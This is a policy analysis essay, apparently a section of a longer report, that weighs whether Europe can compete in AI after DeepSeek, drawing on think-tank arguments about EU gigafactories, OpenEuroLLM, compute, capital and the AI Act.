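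In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the digital policy organisation Open Future doubts that the gigafactories will deliver this independence. Its argument starts with the problem of finding customers. The tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers, large early buyers whose contracts make a site commercially viable. The services they run there may fall outside the site's general sovereignty conditions. European public money could therefore help build data centres that mainly serve Microsoft, Amazon or Google, whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce.

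The Commission has partly guarded against this. A European-controlled body must lead each gigafactory, and the screening of users applies even to capacity that a hyperscaler has rented. A bidder who relies on a few big customers must also present a "time-bound" plan to find others in Europe. These rules protect European control of the site better than European access to it. If European demand grows slowly, the operator will still have loans to repay and will find it hard to turn away the customers whose payments cover them.

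Open Future's other objection, which bears directly on DeepSeek, is that by building ahead of demand the EU is betting that European AI will need computing centres of this kind and size, and is steering developers towards building AI that does. If efficient open models are good enough for most businesses, as Daudet and Kaffee argued in January 2025, Europe may need many ordinary data centres for inference more than it needs seven giant ones. The gigafactories will do inference too, so the money wouldn't be wasted, but the emphasis on size would be harder to defend.

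Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips would still come from America. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them.

### OpenEuroLLM

The EU's main public attempt at an open model is OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began on 1 February 2025. Its 20 partners are universities, supercomputing centres and companies, including LightOn and Aleph Alpha. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it with Peter Sarlin of Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chip company AMD.

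OpenEuroLLM started 12 days after R1 came out, and news reports often treated it as Europe's answer to DeepSeek. But the plan must have predated R1, because 20 organisations could not have formed a consortium and won an EU grant in 12 days. Its aims also differ from DeepSeek's. The partners want to build a family of models that cover all the official EU languages and several others, comply with EU law, and are released with their training data and code. Releasing the data and code would make the models more open than R1, even if they were much less capable.

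Mistral is not a partner in OpenEuroLLM. Hajič said he had approached the company but that no serious discussion followed. Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that such a sprawling consortium could match the focus of a small team like Mistral's.

Other critics complained that the money was spread too thin. The budget is €37.4 million, of which a little over €20 million comes from the EU. That averages €1.87 million per partner, or about €620,000 a year, enough for a small research group at each. Some reports put the budget at €52 million, which would still be only €2.6 million each. The organisers replied that the budget leaves out the largest expense, computing time, which Europe's public supercomputers provide separately.

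This reply also shows why comparing the €37.4 million with DeepSeek's $5.6 million is misleading. OpenEuroLLM's budget is about seven times as large, but it goes largely on salaries and excludes most of the chip time, whereas DeepSeek's figure covers chip time and excludes salaries. A proper comparison would need DeepSeek's wage bill and a market price for OpenEuroLLM's hours on public supercomputers.

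OpenEuroLLM's early releases were modest. With HPLT, a related EU project, it published 38 mostly monolingual reference models of about 2 billion parameters each. These help researchers judge the quality of training data. The final models aren't due until the project ends in early 2028. The separate EuroLLM project, whose 9-billion-parameter model Columbro had praised, has since released a 22-billion-parameter model.

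The largest publicly funded attempt came from Switzerland, outside the EU. In September 2025 the federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, almost the same number as V3. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion, so training Apertus took nearly twice as much compute, but it is well behind V3 on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Stricter data rules may explain some of the difference, since the Swiss team left out websites whose owners had objected. But the team had enough compute for a run of DeepSeek's size, which supports Neil Lawrence's view that much depends on the recipe.

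## Bruegel and the sceptics on computing power and capital

A public laboratory can pay for a training run on DeepSeek's scale, as the Swiss did, without having to earn the money back, but a company can't do that for long. Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, focused on this problem in a March 2025 policy brief, *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*. He concluded that DeepSeek had made it easier for European firms to sell small models and applications, but that a European frontier model remained a very risky investment. He had leaned this way before R1 existed, pointing out in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) that applications below the frontier need far less compute.

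### Why small models may pay and large ones may not

Martens starts with a shortage of data. Until about mid-2024, developers improved their models mainly by pre-training them on more text with more compute. Then they began to run out of human-written text, and extra spending brought smaller gains. They turned to *fine-tuning*, a shorter second stage in which a model learns from problems with the reasoning written out. They also let models reason for longer before answering, which makes inference more expensive.

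This shifts costs from the developer to the user. A developer has to pay for pre-training before selling anything, whereas inference costs money only when someone uses the model, and the customer can cover that cost. Fine-tuning is also an upfront cost, but a much smaller one. A European company can therefore take an existing model, fine-tune it for a particular industry and start selling without first raising billions.

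Recovering the cost of a frontier model is much harder. When several models are about equally good, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running them, leaving nothing to cover pre-training. Microsoft can avoid this problem by selling AI with its office software, and Meta can do so by using AI in advertising. In 2024 Microsoft's revenue was $245 billion and OpenAI's was $5 billion. Martens saw no European company with a global business that could bear such costs.

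The Chinese companies are evidence against this argument. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier. A company can evidently stay close without much revenue if its owners are willing to wait for returns, as High-Flyer was with DeepSeek. Europe may lack patient owners more than it lacks revenue. Mistral comes closest to having a patient owner in ASML, a major shareholder.

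Martens nevertheless wanted Europe to build more data centres. People ask more questions when models are cheaper, and reasoning models use more computing power on each one. He expected this growth in use to outweigh the fall in price. Inference also works best on servers near the user, so some of the new capacity should be in Europe. He left open whether that capacity should be in large centres, small ones or even people's own devices. Growing demand for inference is a good reason to build data centres, but a weaker reason to build gigafactories for very large training runs.

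### What the low cost covered

Martens wrote that DeepSeek's low-cost claim "was based on the cost of fine-tuning only". This is wrong. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nearly all of the $5.6 million went on pre-training, and the figure excluded R1's own training.

The correction helps one half of his argument, since training R1 cost only $294,000, which a small company could easily afford. But he had also used the supposed omission to explain why DeepSeek did not break the trend in costs, suggesting that the combined cost of V3 and R1 would look normal. That combined cost is still less than $6 million, which is very low.

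He also listed Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama among the models that helped to train R1, but DeepSeek says it used R1 to train versions of those models.

### Eight times cheaper and half as good

A better argument that DeepSeek followed the trend comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, guessed that better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability about fourfold each year. The American models that people compared with V3 were about a year old, so an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker, by a factor of about two in the compute needed to match it. Taking both into account, the trend predicts:

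4 (a year's progress) × 2 (the weaker model) = 8 times cheaper

In Martens's summary, DeepSeek made training eight times cheaper but its model was half as good, so the net gain was fourfold, which is on trend. Amodei's arithmetic is the same, but he never said that DeepSeek had achieved the eightfold saving. That was the saving expected from the trend, and he thought DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was eight times cheaper only if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper.

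Martens also attributed DeepSeek's efficiency to the pressure of American export controls. Amodei wrote that the controls were not the main cause.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. With that figure, the trend predicts a model only 3.4 times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reasons to think progress had sped up, and the old estimate left out hardware. But he also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, which is reason to be cautious about his guess. His disclosure about Sonnet is more useful, because it shows that DeepSeek did not do for $6 million what had cost Anthropic billions.

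If DeepSeek was on trend, any competent company, including a European one, should be able to match last year's models for a fraction of what they cost. This supports the claim that Europe can stay close behind the leaders, but weakens the claim that it can compete at the frontier, because the leaders reinvest their savings in better models. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

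He also thought R1 had arrived at a lucky moment. Training in reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could produce good reasoning models. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. He seems to have been wrong about China, whose best open-weight model is slightly closer to the frontier now than R1 was. He was more accurate about Europe. In The Straits Times' *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (2026), Soumaya Keynes counted just one European model among the top 64.

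### How far distillation can take a follower

Distillation can be very cheap. *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French institute IFRI, reports that in early 2025 American researchers made a reasoning model for less than $50 that performed similarly to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples. But they started from a finished Alibaba model, and the reasoning in the examples came from a Google model, so those two companies had already paid for nearly all the development.

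Martens described several limits to distillation. A small model learns less well from a teacher model that is too far ahead of it, much as a primary school class would learn little from a university professor. Developers can forbid distillation in their terms of use, look for suspicious patterns of questions, or charge more for long extractions. And if copying makes large models unprofitable, companies may stop making them, leaving followers with nothing to copy. Pajot added that distillation had reproduced expensive models cheaply but had not yet produced one far superior to those on the market.

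An optimist can answer that many teacher models are now free. DeepSeek expressly permits distillation, and Mistral has used its methods. Much of R1's ability also came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, so a follower with good researchers can add something new.

Stasenko and Langlais (2026), the founders of the French AI company Pleias, raise a different problem in *EU AI*. They argue that building frontier models has become a continuous practice, in which each model helps to prepare data and tests for the next, and that the know-how decays when a company stops. If so, a European firm can't sell applications for five years and then decide to catch up. They do credit Europe's public supercomputers with keeping some of this expertise alive. Pleias trains models and would gain if policymakers agreed, but Aleph Alpha's withdrawal from the field makes the worry plausible.

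### The AI Now Institute's objections

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, responded to the European optimists within days of Nvidia's fall. Its newsletter *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0* gave four reasons why DeepSeek had not made the EU competitive: the distribution networks of big technology companies, the scale of American spending, and Europe's dependence on American cloud providers and American chips. A related article in IPS Journal called the race "rigged from the start".

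AI Now argued that if good models become a cheap commodity, the winners will be companies that can put them in front of millions of existing customers. Google and Microsoft can add a model to products that people already use. DeepSeek is the best counterexample. It had no such customer base, yet its chatbot became the most downloaded app on Apple's App Store on 27 January 2025, as Social Europe's *China’s DeepSeek Is Changing the AI Race* (2025) reported. But a free app is easier to spread than business software, and Mistral has since chosen to reach business customers partly through Microsoft.

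The cloud objection is about inference. AI Now thought Europe's public supercomputers were unlikely to serve large numbers of users, so successful European developers would rent from hyperscalers. It cited Mistral's earlier deal with Microsoft and Silo AI's use of Google Cloud. Optimists can reply that an open-weight model runs on anyone's servers, and that Mistral is building its own. Still, Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

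Some critics think Europe should worry less about this. ICLE's *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, written in May 2026 before the Commission proposed new cloud rules, warns that shutting out American providers would cut European users off from the best systems while the gap is widening.

Chips are the hardest dependence to escape. Nearly every large AI company in Europe relies on Nvidia, and the Biden administration's last export rules had limited supplies to several EU countries, including Poland. DeepSeek succeeded with Nvidia chips under stricter limits, so dependence doesn't rule out success. Europe also has bargaining power, because the most advanced chip factories need ASML's machines. Keynes reports that Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, thanks largely to ASML, so Europe is already earning money from the AI boom without a frontier model. But Nvidia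 would be hard to replace. Epoch AI expects even Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### The gap in compute and capital in 2026

AI Now's remaining objection was that Europe had never been able to match American spending. It called the EU's latest €1.5 billion for high-performance computing "a drop in the ocean". Europe still has far less computing power than the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario that a group of AI researchers published in June 2026, puts Europe's share of global AI compute at about 5%. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

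Europe is forecast to have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year. If that total has roughly doubled since then, as the forecast's growth rate implies, Europe's share is now closer to 3% than 5%, though the forecast's list of European sites is incomplete.

The best reply to all this is China. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, about the same as Europe's share, and they train some of the best open-weight models in the world. But the two figures are not quite comparable:

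- The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total. Including them would raise its share to 7% or 8%.
- The European figure counts chips located in Europe, whoever owns them. European companies control less than 5%.

Even so, the comparison shows that a region with a small share of the world's chips need not be far behind in AI. The size of that share probably matters less than how much of it goes to a few strong developers.

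Mistral hopes to have a gigawatt of power by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, already had 946 megawatts in September 2026. If Mistral succeeds, it will have about as much power in 2030 as a single competitor's site had four years earlier, though newer chips will get more computation out of it. But Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a country can produce strong models without matching the largest American sites.

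The gap in capital is harder to dismiss. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Mistral's record €3 billion round would cover a little over one day of that spending. Much of the money pays for chips that the leading laboratories don't use, so the total overstates what a single competitor needs. But Epoch AI expects those laboratories to take a larger share within a few years, which would make it harder for anyone else to keep up.

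Some Europeans want to close the gap outright. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, a coalition that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 gigawatts by 2031. A 15% share would be about 56 gigawatts, but known or announced projects would give Europe 21. Keynes mentions a bolder idea, that the EU could spend about €800 billion over three years to build a frontier model, and compares it to her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter.

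### Small models, open models and the rules

Several think tanks looked for a way to compete without spending on this scale. Pajot wanted Europe to build on open innovation. He thought DeepSeek had taken the place in open-source AI that Europeans should have occupied, and that efficiency now counted as well as raw computing power. He thought infrastructure still mattered, since DeepSeek's success had shown the value of running one's own data centres, but he wanted Europeans to pool their computing and research instead of copying the American belief that bigger is better. European governments find pooling difficult, and Pajot himself called the prospect "remote", though OpenEuroLLM is at least a start.

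The European Council on Foreign Relations was more willing to leave hardware to others. In early 2025, its *Deep pockets, DeepSeek, and the EU’s digital drift* advised the EU to stop trying to catch up on AI infrastructure and develop small models for industries such as energy, carmaking and pharmaceuticals, where Europe has large companies with valuable data. This is a strong version of the products claim, but if the models succeed, someone will still have to supply the computing power to run them.

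A later ECFR article, *Tomorrow's market today*, argues instead for investing in compute. A megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. Used to power the newest AI chips, it would bring in around $8,540 at Amazon's list prices for renting them, though most of that revenue would have to pay for the chips and the building. ECFR's publications represent only their authors' views, so this is not necessarily a change of position.

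*Europe’s hidden AI champions are vital in its quest to becoming a* (2025), from CEPS, another Brussels think tank, complained that Europeans overlook their existing successes, such as DeepL in translation and Black Forest Labs in image generation. CEPS warned that catching up would not be "that straightforward" and asked for more compute, skills and investment. It also wanted public buyers to favour European suppliers, and criticised the European Parliament for hiring Anthropic to improve access to its archives. DeepL and Black Forest Labs are good evidence that Europeans can lead in a specialised market, but weaker evidence that they can lead in general models, where customers can switch more easily to whichever is best.

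Laura Caroli, writing for CSIS, thought much would depend on the EU's AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training V3 took about a third of that, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. If regulators treated models like R1 as mere fine-tuning, she wrote, hundreds of European start-ups could escape most of the rules and quickly become able to compete with the American giants. She preferred to count R1 as a new model, so that others like it would at least have to meet the rules on transparency and copyright, and argued that European firms could win customers' trust by complying.

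The Commission's July 2025 guidelines mostly took the opposite approach. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1's extra training used far less than that. The hundreds of competitive start-ups have not appeared, which suggests that the AI Act was not the main obstacle.

### Whether Europe should race at all

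AI Now questioned whether Europe should accept the idea of a race more than whether it could win. It objected to the environmental impact of ever larger models, their handling of personal data and the harm from badly designed applications. It also argued that talk of a race rushes governments into spending money before they decide what they want AI to do. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. Bruegel argued that no lead lasts long because followers can copy the leaders, and that Europe gains more by using AI well than by developing it. It would limit public investment in compute to what the economy needs to survive a disruption, which is more restrictive than Martens's advice a year earlier.

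Four months later, on 12 June 2026, the American government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The EU then had to negotiate with the White House over access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Even the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access. Stasenko and Langlais took the episode as proof that a company building on foreign models depends on others to keep its place in the market.

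That is true of closed models, but the order covered only the newest two, and no government can switch off an open-weight model that a company has already downloaded. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Bruegel's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025) had warned that American and Chinese AI might split into separate worlds and that Europe would struggle to work in both. A European model some months behind the frontier would be useful insurance against this, even if it never took the lead.
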